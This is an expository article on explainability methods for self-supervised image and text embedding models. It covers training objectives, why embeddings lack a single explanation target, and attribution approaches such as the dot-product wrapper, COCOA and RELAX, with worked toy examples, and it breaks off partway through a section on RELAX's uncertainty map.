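# Explaining self-supervised representation models: methods and their limits

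## What does a self-supervised model produce, and why is it hard to explain?

A self-supervised representation model is a neural network, called an encoder, that turns an input such as a photograph, a video clip or a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The training is "self-supervised" because developers build the task from the data itself, for instance by matching two crops of one photograph, and so need no labels written by people. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* divides the procedure into two steps, inventing a target for every image and then applying ordinary supervised learning to predict it. Researchers call the invented task a pretext task because they want the trained encoder and have little use for the task's answers.

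An embedding is much smaller than the image behind it. The encoders that Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained output 384, 768 or 2,048 numbers per image, depending on the network. The numbers become useful in comparisons. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ divided by their lengths:

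$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A photo search engine can embed a million pictures once, then embed each picture a user submits and return the stored pictures whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it.

A downstream task is any later use of the embeddings, such as search or classification. Classification requires little beyond the embeddings and some labelled images. Caron and colleagues froze an encoder, stored the embeddings of labelled training images, and classified each new image by a vote among its nearest stored neighbours. With a small encoder, this reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The more common method is a probe, a small classifier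 trained on the frozen encoder's embeddings.

### How the encoders learn

The best-known contrastive method is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Each training image yields two "views" through random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder embeds both, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps each embedding to a shorter vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the training loss is

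$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the other views in the batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls as the two views of one image move together and as views of other images move away. After training, Chen and colleagues threw the projection head away and kept the encoder. They also noticed a shortcut: crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so a network may be able to match them by colour histogram alone. They conjectured that this is why colour distortion matters so much to the quality of the result. What an encoder relies on can therefore turn on a detail of its training that nobody could guess from the finished vectors.

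Comparing an image with thousands of others prevents collapse, a failure in which the encoder matches all views perfectly by giving every input the same vector. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) prevents collapse without these comparisons. It takes the outputs for two views of a whole batch and computes how strongly each coordinate of one set correlates with each coordinate of the other. Training pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity, with ones on the diagonal so that each coordinate agrees across views, and zeros elsewhere so that no two coordinates carry the same information. The paper calls the encoder's output a "representation" and uses "embedding" only for the output of the projection head. VICReg keeps the architecture but changes the loss, and *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) extends the idea from pairs of coordinates to larger groups.

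DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student processes large and small crops of an image, while the teacher processes only the large ones, and training adjusts the student until its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for another. The teacher's weights are not trained directly but are a slowly moving average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output, centring and sharpening, prevent collapse. DINOv2 added a second objective, which *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes as matching the student's predictions for hidden patches to the teacher's output for the same patches in full view. The current version, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), scaled the method to 7 billion parameters and then distilled the resulting model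 into smaller encoders by training them to reproduce its outputs. Meta's *INTRODUCING DINOV3* gives the training set as 1.7 billion images and lists uses including object detection and measuring the height of forest canopies from satellite pictures.

Masked autoencoders do not use paired views. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut an image into patches, hide 75% of them at random and run the encoder on the rest. A decoder then predicts the missing pixels, and the loss is the squared error on the hidden patches. They hide so many because, when only a few patches are missing, a network can extend the neighbouring textures without encoding what the picture shows. The decoder is discarded after training. Siméoni and colleagues trace the joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, back to this method. JEPAs predict the embedding of the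 hidden region instead of its pixels, and V-JEPA 2.1 is a recent example for video. *OmniRAS* (2026), a study of surgical video, explains that this change frees the model from having to reconstruct appearance that it cannot infer, such as smoke or glints on an instrument.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text and trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder on them together. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N^2$ possible pairings of image and text, and training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true ones while lowering that of the others. There is no settled view on whether this counts as self-supervised. Radford and colleagues note that earlier authors had described similar training as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, and Siméoni and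 colleagues class CLIP as weakly supervised. The distinction matters little for explanation, because CLIP's image encoder, like a self-supervised one, outputs a vector without labels.

CLIP's descendants include SigLIP and its successor *SigLIP 2* (2025), which adds self-distillation and masked prediction from the DINO line for the last fifth of its training. Combining methods this way is now common. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) distilled SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and the segmentation model SAM 3 into one encoder. The model that Csákány released in late November (*Clipstral*, 2026) also keeps CLIP's two-encoder layout, with one encoder for images and video and another for text in many languages.

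### What an attribution method needs

Most tools for explaining neural networks come from work on classifiers. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) describes a large group of them as post-hoc, meaning that a user applies them to a trained model. Many post-hoc tools are attribution methods, which score each part of the input (a pixel, a patch, a word) by its contribution to the output. The scores form a heatmap when drawn over an image.

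Suppose a classifier with 1,000 outputs, one per category, labels a photograph "dog". To explain that label, the user selects the dog score and ignores the other 999. The simplest attribution method computes the derivative of the dog score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a more careful method, adds up such derivatives along a path from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the photograph. Its attributions sum to the photograph's dog score minus the black image's dog score, a property called completeness.

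Both methods need a single number to explain, called the explanation target. One method takes the target's derivative with respect to each pixel, and the other splits the target into shares that add up to it. Choosing a target is easy for a classifier because the user knows what each output stands for. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with an idealised model of prostate cancer that outputs the risk of death with treatment and the risk without it. A doctor can ask for an explanation of either risk, or of the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment.

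### Why an embedding offers no such number

The procedure fails at its first step when an encoder replaces the classifier, because an encoder has no dog score to select. The small version of DINOv3 turns any image into 384 numbers, and Jensen (2026) remarks in *Playing with Vision Embeddings* that nobody can make sense of them by reading them one after another. One could compute the derivative of each number with respect to every input value, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. The full table would have about 58 million entries, and one would still have to reduce it to one score per pixel.

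Averaging over the coordinates looks like a natural way to do that. A toy encoder with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show why it fails:

$$f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$$

The derivatives of the coordinate $x_1 + x_2$ with respect to the two inputs are (1, 1), and those of the coordinate $x_2$ are (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 1), so $x_2$ appears twice as important as $x_1$. Now rotate the embedding space by 90 degrees, which sends every point $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. The encoder becomes

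$$f'(x) = (-x_2,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

with derivatives (0, −1) and (1, 1). The average is now (0.5, 0), and $x_2$ appears not to matter at all.

The rotation doesn't change any similarities. Before it, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) had the embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of about 0.71. After it, they have the embeddings (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the cosine is still about 0.71. The same holds for every other pair, since a rotation preserves lengths and angles. A search engine would return the same results in the same order from either encoder, even though one heatmap marks both halves of the input as relevant and the other marks only one.

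Averaging absolute values prevents the minus sign from making the two contributions cancel, but a 45-degree rotation still changes the importances from (0.5, 1) to roughly (0.71, 0.71), so an input that counted twice as much as its neighbour now counts the same. This happens because the method treats the individual axes as meaningful. Crabbé and van der Schaar argue more generally that an explanation of an embedding should stay the same under all orthogonal transformations (rotations, reflections and swaps of axes), because these are the ones that preserve the geometry of the embedding space.

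Training also does little to single out one set of axes. SimCLR's loss depends only on cosines between the vectors $z$, and rotating the embeddings that feed the projection head leaves $z$ and the loss unchanged if the head's first layer is given the opposite rotation. A linear probe can compensate for a rotation in the same way. The architecture may still favour some axes, although these don't come with labels for what they represent. For instance, a standard ResNet ends by averaging activations that are never negative, and most rotations would introduce negative values.

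Designing each coordinate to have a meaning may not be enough to make a representation easy to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested disentangled autoencoders, small networks whose training encourages each coordinate to follow one factor of the image, such as the position or scale of a shape. They drew a heatmap for each coordinate and found the results hard to read. The region a coordinate highlighted could change completely between two similar images, and several coordinates often highlighted the same region. Stronger disentanglement did not reliably help. It made the heatmaps of different coordinates slightly less alike on handwritten digits but more alike on simple geometric shapes. They attribute this to position and scale both being visible at a shape's edges, so that two coordinates with different meanings can depend on the same pixels. These networks had only three or six coordinates,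 so the result is only suggestive for large encoders.

A more promising target for explanation is a quantity that rotation doesn't change, which in practice means one made from dot products. In the toy encoder, for example, summing the squared derivatives over the coordinates gives importances of (1, 2) for the original version and both rotated ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar's "label-free" wrapper also uses a dot product, but in a way that lets existing attribution methods run unchanged.

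### Explaining the embedding or explaining a prediction

One way around this problem is to train a probe on the embeddings and explain the probe's output. The probe provides a labelled score, so every classifier method works again. However, the resulting prediction-level explanation describes the encoder only to the extent that the probe's task uses it. For example, a probe that reads only the coordinate $x_2$ of the original toy encoder gives the importances (0, 1), so $x_1$ is irrelevant to the probe. Yet changing $x_1$ moves the embedding and would alter what a search engine returns.

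A representation-level explanation accounts for the embedding itself, or for the similarity between embeddings, and needs no downstream label. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, call this line of work R-XAI, short for representation learning explainable artificial intelligence. Most of the methods in their overview score parts of the input, so the name covers only part of the field.

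A user can ask several different questions about an embedding. Suppose a photo search for a picture of a husky in the snow returns a picture of a wolf in the snow. The user may ask which parts of the husky picture shaped its embedding, and a heatmap over that one picture can answer this. If the user asks why the two pictures are so close together, the explanation must account for the similarity score, which depends on both pictures. The snow may contribute a great deal to this match and nothing to a match with a husky on a sofa.

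The user may also want to know which training examples are related to the embedding. They can look for training images with nearby embeddings, or estimate how the loss on the husky picture would change if a given image had been missing from the training set. Finally, they may want to know which concepts the embedding contains, whether "snow", "pointed ears" or something people have no word for. A sparse autoencoder can help by rewriting the embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 directions for vectors of 1,024 numbers.

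## How can one number stand in for a whole embedding?

An encoder with 384 outputs produces 384 numbers, but an attribution method can explain only one. Crabbé and van der Schaar derive a single number by starting with an ordinary classifier. They suggest computing a heatmap for every class, rather than only the most probable one, and adding the heatmaps together, each weighted by the probability of its class. For an encoder, this means adding one heatmap per coordinate, weighted by the coordinate's value. A coordinate therefore contributes a lot when its value for the input is large and nothing when it is zero.

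Done literally, this would take 384 runs of the attribution method per image. One run is enough if the method is linear, meaning that its scores for a weighted sum of functions equal the same weighted sum of its scores for each function. Integrated gradients and most other common methods are linear, while a method that takes absolute values at the end is not. With a linear method, the weighted sum of heatmaps is the heatmap of the weighted sum. So the user fixes the input $x$ and explains the function

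$$g(x') = f(x)\cdot f(x') = \sum_j f_j(x)\,f_j(x')$$

Here $f(x)$ is a constant vector, and $x'$ is the input that the attribution method varies. In software, $g$ is a short wrapper around the encoder that returns one number, which any existing attribution code can treat as a class score.

Take the toy encoder $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2,\; x_2)$ and the input $x = (1, 2)$. The embedding is (3, 2), so

$$g(x') = 3(x_1' + x_2') + 2x_2' = 3x_1' + 5x_2'$$

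With (0, 0) as the reference input, integrated gradients multiplies each slope by its input's distance from the reference. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 for $x_1$ and 2 × 5 = 10 for $x_2$. They add up to 13, which is the squared length of the embedding, 3² + 2².

### Completeness and rotation

The sum of 13 is no coincidence. Under completeness, the scores add up to the target's value at $x$ less a constant, and for $g$ that value is $f(x)\cdot f(x)$, the squared length. Writing $b_i$ for the score of input part $i$, this gives

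$$\sum_i b_i = g(x) - b_0 = \|f(x)\|^2 - b_0$$

The constant $b_0$ depends on the method. For integrated gradients, it is the value of $g$ at the reference input $\bar{x}$, which is $f(x)\cdot f(\bar{x})$. For SHAP, which averages over many inputs, it is the expected value of $g$. An earlier result of this kind, for layer-wise relevance propagation, held only for networks whose bias terms are all zero.

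The reference input affects the individual scores as well as the total. If the reference in the toy example is (1, 0) and the encoder and input stay the same, the constant is 3 and the scores become 0 and 10. The score for $x_1$ is 0 because $x_1$ has the same value in the input and the reference. For the same reason, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero when the reference is a black image.

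If $R$ is a rotation, a reflection or a swap of axes, then $Rf(x)\cdot Rf(x') = f(x)\cdot f(x')$, so $g$ is unchanged and every attribution method returns the same scores. The 90-degree rotation that changed the averaged derivatives turns the toy embedding into (−2, 3), and $g(x')$ becomes $-2(-x_2') + 3(x_1' + x_2')$, which is still $3x_1' + 5x_2'$. Each coordinate appears twice, once as a weight and once as a function, so a change of sign cancels.

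This invariance does not extend to shifts. Adding (10, 0) to every toy embedding leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged but changes the scores from 3 and 10 to 13 and 30. If all of an encoder's embeddings share a large component, the heatmap will mostly describe that component, even for inputs that differ in every way a user cares about.

### Does adding up the coordinates discard meaning?

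A sum over coordinates would be a poor choice if each coordinate had its own meaning. To examine this, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 disentangled autoencoders on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 120 on the geometric shapes of dSprites. They set the parameter $\beta$, which controls the strength of disentanglement, to 1, 5 or 10. For each network, they measured how strongly the heatmaps of different coordinates correlated.

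The Spearman rank correlation between $\beta$ and the similarity between coordinates' heatmaps was −0.15 on MNIST and +0.43 on dSprites. It would be clearly negative if disentanglement gave each coordinate its own part of the picture. For their inspection by eye, Crabbé and van der Schaar picked the most favourable cases, the networks whose coordinates had the least similar heatmaps. For dSprites, that network had $\beta = 1$, the weakest setting.

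They conclude that the weighted sum loses nothing interpretable. The evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that adding the heatmaps together lost little because the separate ones were hard to read. A heatmap shows where a coordinate gets its information but not what the coordinate computes from it. Someone who already knows which coordinate encodes scale can explain that coordinate directly, without the wrapper.

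The sum makes it possible to compare encoders even when their coordinates are unrelated and nobody knows what they mean. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared four encoders for MNIST. Three came from autoencoders trained to reconstruct, denoise or fill in images, and the fourth was a classifier with its last layer removed. The correlations between their heatmaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, about what earlier research found between two people's eye fixations. The autoencoders' heatmaps differed from one another at least as much as they differed from the classifier's, so changing the pretext task altered the heatmaps about as much as introducing labels did, at least for small networks on small images.

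### Where the gradient vanishes

The plain gradient, the derivative of the target at the input itself, has an awkward property here. Let $J(x)$ be the table of derivatives of the embedding's coordinates with respect to the input. At $x' = x$,

$$\nabla g = J(x)^\top f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \|f(x)\|^2$$

We can check this with the toy encoder. The squared length of its embedding is $(x_1 + x_2)^2 + x_2^2$, which has derivatives (6, 10) at the input (1, 2). Halving these gives (3, 5), the slopes of $g$.

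A plain gradient heatmap of the wrapper therefore shows which pixels would make the embedding longer or shorter. It gives no information about the embedding's direction, which is all that a search by cosine similarity uses. However, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, interpret length as a sign of the network's confidence. They trained SimCLR and a related method, SimSiam, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and measured embeddings before normalisation. Embeddings of unseen CIFAR-10 images were slightly shorter than those of the training images, and embeddings of images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, were much shorter. If this interpretation is right, a gradient heatmap may show what makes a picture familiar to the encoder, which is probably not what the user wanted to know.

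If the encoder rescales its embeddings to length one, the squared length is 1 for every input, so its gradient is zero and the heatmap is blank. Using cosine similarity as the target also gives a blank heatmap, because the cosine between $f(x')$ and $f(x)$ reaches its maximum of 1 at $x' = x$, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its maximum. Draganov and colleagues, who study training speed, use a more general formula in which the gradient of the cosine with respect to an embedding $z$ has size $\sin(\phi)/\|z\|$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two embeddings. When an input is compared with itself, this angle is zero, so the gradient is also zero.

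This disables plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, does little better, because opposite perturbations near a maximum produce opposite gradients that mostly cancel. The failure may be hard to notice, because plotting software that stretches the scores over the full colour range will turn rounding errors into a colourful heatmap.

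Methods that use a reference input or masks avoid the zero gradient at $x$ because they evaluate the target away from $x$. Suppose the toy encoder rescales its output to length one. Replacing $x_2$ with zero turns the embedding from the direction of (3, 2) to that of (1, 0), and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.83. Replacing $x_1$ with zero gives the direction of (2, 2) and a cosine of 0.98. A masking method would rank $x_2$ well above $x_1$, whereas the gradient gives both a score of zero. Integrated gradients with (1, 0) as the reference assigns $x_2$ the same drop of 0.17 that masking gives. But the reference must have an embedding that points in a different direction from that of $x$. The toy embedding points the same way all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 2), so integrated gradients with (0, 0) as the reference would give both $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of zero.

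Cosine similarity also causes trouble when the two inputs differ. *GAM* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM does poorly on the cosine similarity between two images' embeddings. Even when the embeddings have no negative entries, the derivatives of the cosine with respect to them can be negative, unlike those of a dot product, and these negative values may mask regions that matter.

Layer-wise relevance propagation has a related problem. It starts from the target's value and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. But rescaling an embedding doesn't change its cosine with anything, so the contributions of its coordinates add up to zero, whatever the cosine is. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the two embedding lengths in the cosine's denominator as constants. Its target is the cosine between an image and its mirror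 image, which then equals Crabbé and van der Schaar's dot product divided by a fixed number, with the mirror image in place of the original.

They applied the method to six public encoders with the same architecture but different pretraining, and found that the training objective, rather than the architecture, determined which parts of the image counted as evidence. Completeness holds only loosely by the time the scores reach the pixels. In their tests on class scores, the pixel scores added up to between 13% and 77% of the target, depending on the network.

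### Replacing the input with a corpus

So far the target has been the input's similarity to itself or to a mirrored copy. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* that such a target is hard to interpret. A high score for a pixel means that removing it would move the embedding away from its original position, but this could be in any direction, including towards regions that no natural image occupies. The target also cannot explain how the input relates to other inputs, such as why a picture is similar to pictures of dogs.

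Their method, COCOA, compares the input with two sets of examples that the user chooses. The corpus $C$ contains examples of whatever the user is asking about, and the foil $F$ contains examples to contrast it with. The target is the average cosine similarity to the corpus minus the average cosine similarity to the foil:

$$\gamma(x') = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'), f(c)\big) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{v \in F} \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x'), f(v)\big)$$

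As with the wrapper, $\gamma$ is a single number that any attribution method can explain. Under a complete method with a reference input, the scores add up to $\gamma$ at the input minus $\gamma$ at the reference. Geometrically, $\gamma$ is the dot product of the input's embedding, rescaled to length one, with a fixed direction in the embedding space. That direction is the average of the corpus's rescaled embeddings minus the average of the foil's. The subtraction removes whatever the two averages have in common, including much of the shared component that can dominate the original wrapper.

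Plain gradients work again in most cases, because the input's embedding rarely points exactly along this direction. But if the corpus contains only the input itself, the corpus term has zero gradient, and a gradient heatmap would depend only on the foil.

Lin and colleagues tested COCOA on SimCLR trained on ImageNet, SimSiam trained on CIFAR-10, and a supervised classifier of bone X-rays with its last layer removed. Each corpus held 100 images of one class, and the foil was 1,500 random training images. To score a heatmap, they started from a blurred copy of the image and restored its pixels in order of importance. As they did so, they recorded the probability that a classifier on top of the embedding gave to the corpus's class. The area under the resulting curve is the insertion score, and higher is better. The table shows the scores for heatmaps made with RISE, a method based on random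 masks. The image belonged to the corpus's class in the columns marked "same" but not in those marked "different".

| Target | ImageNet, same | CIFAR-10, same | X-rays, same | CIFAR-10, different | X-rays, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the input itself | 0.396 | 0.630 | 0.704 | 0.039 | 0.330 |
| The same, minus the foil | 0.424 | 0.632 | 0.730 | 0.040 | 0.307 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.394 | 0.588 | 0.701 | 0.086 | 0.497 |
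| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | 0.456 | 0.663 | 0.840 | 0.107 | 0.590 |
| Random order of pixels | 0.269 | 0.329 | 0.624 | 0.070 | 0.406 |

For images of the same class as the corpus, similarity to the corpus alone works no better than similarity to the input itself, and the gain comes from combining the corpus with a foil. For images of another class, the corpus is essential. Similarity to the input itself then scores below a random order, as expected, because the pixels that determine a dog's embedding are poor evidence for "cat".

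COCOA did not always score best. With integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, similarity to the input scored 0.403 against COCOA's 0.386 when the classes matched. On ImageNet with different classes, COCOA scored roughly twice as high as random under RISE, but the scores were only 0.001 and 0.0005, so its top-ranked pixels did little to make the classifier predict the other class.

COCOA should also do well on this test because a direction from the average of all images towards the average of one class is already a crude linear classifier for that class, and the test measures success with another classifier for the same class. COCOA is therefore closer to a prediction-level explanation than its name implies, with a corpus of 100 dog pictures replacing the label "dog". It still requires less training and labelling. Lin and colleagues report that a corpus of one image can be enough and that results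 barely change beyond 20, so a user can ask about a class that nobody labelled when the encoder was trained.

### How the corpus and foil shape the answer

The toy encoder shows how much the scores depend on the foil. This example uses dot products instead of cosines to keep the arithmetic simple. The corpus is the single input (1, 1), with embedding (2, 1), and the foil is the input (0, 1), with embedding (1, 1). The difference is (1, 0), so the target is $x_1' + x_2'$, and the scores for the input (1, 2) are 1 and 2. If the foil is instead (3, 0), whose embedding is also (3, 0), the difference is (−1, 1), the target reduces to $-x_1'$, and the scores for the same input are −1 and 0. The second coordinate, which had the larger score with the first foil, now has a score of zero.

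The same thing could happen to a background in real pictures. Suppose a user asks why a husky in the snow resembles a corpus of wolves in the snow. The snow is likely to score highly against a foil of random photographs, because few of them contain any. If the foil is other snowy scenes, most of the snow's contribution should cancel, leaving the animal's. Each heatmap would be correct for its own foil, so a COCOA heatmap is hard to interpret without knowing the corpus and foil.

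Lin and colleagues prove that the target for a mixed corpus is the average of the targets for its parts, weighted by their size, so the proportions are another choice for the user. With ninety dog pictures and ten cat pictures, the target is nine-tenths of the target for dogs plus one-tenth of the target for cats, even if the user didn't choose that mix deliberately.

The size of a random foil matters less. By the paper's bound, about 1,060 examples are enough to estimate the foil's average similarity to within 0.05 with 99% probability if embeddings have no negative entries. About four times as many are enough if embeddings have negative entries. In the experiments, foils of 100 and 5,000 images performed about equally well.

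A corpus can also be a single picture. To study which parts of an image survive SimCLR's augmentations, Lin and colleagues explained altered versions of a photograph with the original as the corpus. For an English springer spaniel, the heatmaps highlighted the face in every version that a probe classified correctly. When they rotated the picture by 90 degrees, a change that SimCLR's training had not included, the probe classified it as a llama and the heatmap highlighted the body instead. When they cut the piping out of a picture of a French horn, the probe misclassified it and the heatmap highlighted only the player's face. The authors describe only a few pictures, by eye, so these examples illustrate a use of the method more than they establish what SimCLR preserves.

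CLIP's text encoder puts captions in the same space as images, so the corpus can be written in words. Lin and colleagues used the caption "This is a photo of a P", where P is a chosen noun. The foil was either one contrasting caption or the names of the other CIFAR-100 classes. In a picture of a bicycle and a car, changing the noun moved the heatmap from one to the other. When the target was the image's similarity to itself, most heatmaps were scattered, and those for a mountain landscape did not show whether the mountain or the clouds mattered more.

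Nishankar and colleagues later explained the cosine between an image and one caption, without a foil. A koala picture had a cosine of 0.33 with the matching caption and 0.20 with "a photo of a car". The unrelated caption scored well over half as high as the matching one, which suggests that much of the score has little to do with koalas. Subtracting a foil is meant to remove that part. Nishankar and colleagues present their CLIP heatmaps only as illustrations because CLIP's evidence was diffuse and located objects poorly.

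Whichever foil is used, COCOA depends on the encoder having learned what the examples in the corpus have in common. If it hasn't, the corpus's average embedding won't contain that information, but COCOA will still return a heatmap, and the user can't tell from the heatmap that anything is wrong. Lin and colleagues suggest first checking whether the embeddings contain the information.

### Distances and copied encoders

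*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), a method for classifiers of microscope slides in pathology, reduces a vector of outputs to one number by taking the squared distance between the model's outputs for the input and for the reference. It then integrates the gradients of that distance. The classifier's outputs are class scores, but the formula works for any vector. With the toy encoder and the reference (0, 0), it again gives 3 and 10, as it must whenever the encoder is linear and the reference's embedding is zero.

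A distance has two advantages as a target. Shifting or rotating the embedding space does not change it, and its gradient vanishes at the reference instead of at the input, so even plain gradients remain usable. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so it is equivalent to COCOA with no corpus and the reference as the only foil. The reference then determines both what is being explained and where the attribution starts, and the paper notes that a suitable reference is hard to define in pathology.

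Every target in this section requires a function that can embed a new input, and some widely used embeddings have no such function. People often plot embeddings with t-SNE or UMAP, which arrange a whole dataset on a plane at once. Each point's position depends on all the others, so there is no $f(x')$ to evaluate for an altered image. *MEDALLION* (2026) trains a neural network to reproduce the finished positions by minimising the average squared error, then applies attribution methods to the network. The network can also position inputs that were not in the original plot. But the attributions explain the network, not the original plot. A small average error means that the network places the original points close to their original positions, but attribution methods also depend on how it responds to inputs between and around those points, where there are no original positions to compare with.

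## What does hiding parts of an input reveal about its embedding?

A direct test of whether an encoder relies on part of a picture is to hide that part and embed the picture again. If the embedding hardly changes, the part probably contributed little. This test needs no labels or gradients, and it avoids the blank heatmaps that gradients give when the target compares an input with itself. Choosing what to hide is difficult, because hiding one pixel at a time barely changes the embedding, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has far too many combinations of pixels to try them all.

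*RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2023) samples the combinations of hidden parts at random. It adapts RISE, the random-mask method that Lin and colleagues used to draw heatmaps for COCOA. RISE records a classifier's probability for each masked image, and RELAX replaces that probability with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the masked image and the original.

### How RELAX scores a pixel

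RELAX starts with a 7 by 7 grid and sets each cell at random to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide). It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that values change gradually, and cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random position to use as the mask. Multiplying the image by this mask leaves some regions intact and fades others to a uniform colour. The encoder embeds the masked image, and RELAX records the cosine similarity between this embedding and the full image's. It repeats this for 3,000 masks.

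A pixel's score is the average of these similarities, weighted by how much of the pixel each mask keeps:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} M_{ij}(n)\, s(h, \bar h_n)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} M_{ij}(n)}$$

Here $h$ is the embedding of the full image, $\bar h_n$ is the embedding of the $n$th masked image, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $M_{ij}(n)$ is the $n$th mask's value at pixel $(i,j)$. This formula divides by the sum of the mask values, like the version used in the paper's experiments, while the paper's main definition divides by $N$. Dividing by $N$ would lower the score of any pixel that the random masks happened to hide more often.

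Suppose a picture has only two regions, a husky and the snow around it. There are then four possible masks, with these invented similarities:

| Mask keeps | Similarity to the full picture |
|---|---|
| Husky and snow | 1.0 |
| Husky only | 0.8 |
| Snow only | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

Two masks keep the husky, so its score is (1.0 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. The snow preserves little of the embedding by itself, but its score is still (1.0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.7 because even a region with no effect would score 0.6, the average over all four masks. Keeping such a region would not change the similarity. The husky is therefore 0.3 above an irrelevant region, and the snow is 0.1 above. RELAX also lacks completeness, so the sum of 0.9 and 0.7 has no meaning.

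In practice, pixels' scores can lie close together. In an appendix to *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm and colleagues masked 1,000 photographs 1,000 times each and found similarities between 0.5 and 0.84 for a small ResNet. A pixel's score is an average of such similarities, so it must fall in the same range. The reds and blues of a heatmap may therefore represent small differences in score.

The coarse grid is deliberate. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers*, the inventors of RISE considered full-resolution masks computationally infeasible and likely to have adversarial effects, where tiny patterns mislead the network. RELAX failed to explain the embedding when Wickstrøm and colleagues hid individual pixels at random. Such masks hide an equal share of every object and never a whole one. But because each grid cell is 32 pixels wide, RELAX will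 blur anything much smaller, such as the husky's eye.

Because RELAX needs only embeddings, it works for any function that turns an image into a vector. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to histograms of oriented gradients, a hand-designed method that predates deep learning. In a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the embeddings from two self-supervised encoders depended mostly on the cat, while the histogram vector depended heavily on a cord running along the stairs.

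### How many masks are enough?

Each new set of random masks gives a slightly different heatmap. To limit the error, Wickstrøm and colleagues derive a bound from McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent random variables. Let $t$ be the error that a user will accept in a pixel's score and $\delta$ the chance of exceeding it. It is then enough that

$$N \ge \frac{-\ln(\delta/2)}{2t^2}$$

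For an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence, both $t$ and $\delta$ are 0.01. The numerator is −ln(0.005), or about 5.3, and the denominator is 0.0002, so the bound requires about 26,500 masks. But the preprint of *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) states that 3,000 masks are enough, and the journal version repeats the claim. By the paper's own formula, 3,000 masks guarantee an error of about 0.03 at that confidence. The formula gives no guarantee for an error of 0.01 with 3,000 masks, because its upper bound on the probability of a larger error is 1.1, and a probability can never be more than 1 anyway.

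The bound is conservative, however, because it allows for similarities anywhere between 0 and 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the error on ten photographs, using scores from 10,000 masks as the true values, and found that it was much smaller than the bound. So 3,000 masks may well be enough in practice, even though the stated guarantee is wrong. The bound also applies to each pixel separately, so with 99% confidence per pixel, about 500 of the 50,176 pixels could still have errors larger than the bound.

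To reduce the number of masks, the appendix to *REPEAT* multiplies the bound by the range of the similarities, 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34. For an error of 0.035 with 95% confidence, this gives 512 masks, but the appendix states 1,258. The range of 0.34 is also too small, because the bound applies to the similarity multiplied by the mask's value, and this product is 0 whenever the mask hides the pixel. Using the range from 0 to 0.84 gives about 1,265 masks, close to the stated number. The appendix then allows an error of 0.04 and uses about 1,000 masks, which is enough under the formula with the wider range.

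### When is a score uncertain?

RELAX produces a second map, which its authors call uncertainty. It shows the variance of the similarities around each pixel's score, with the same weights as before:

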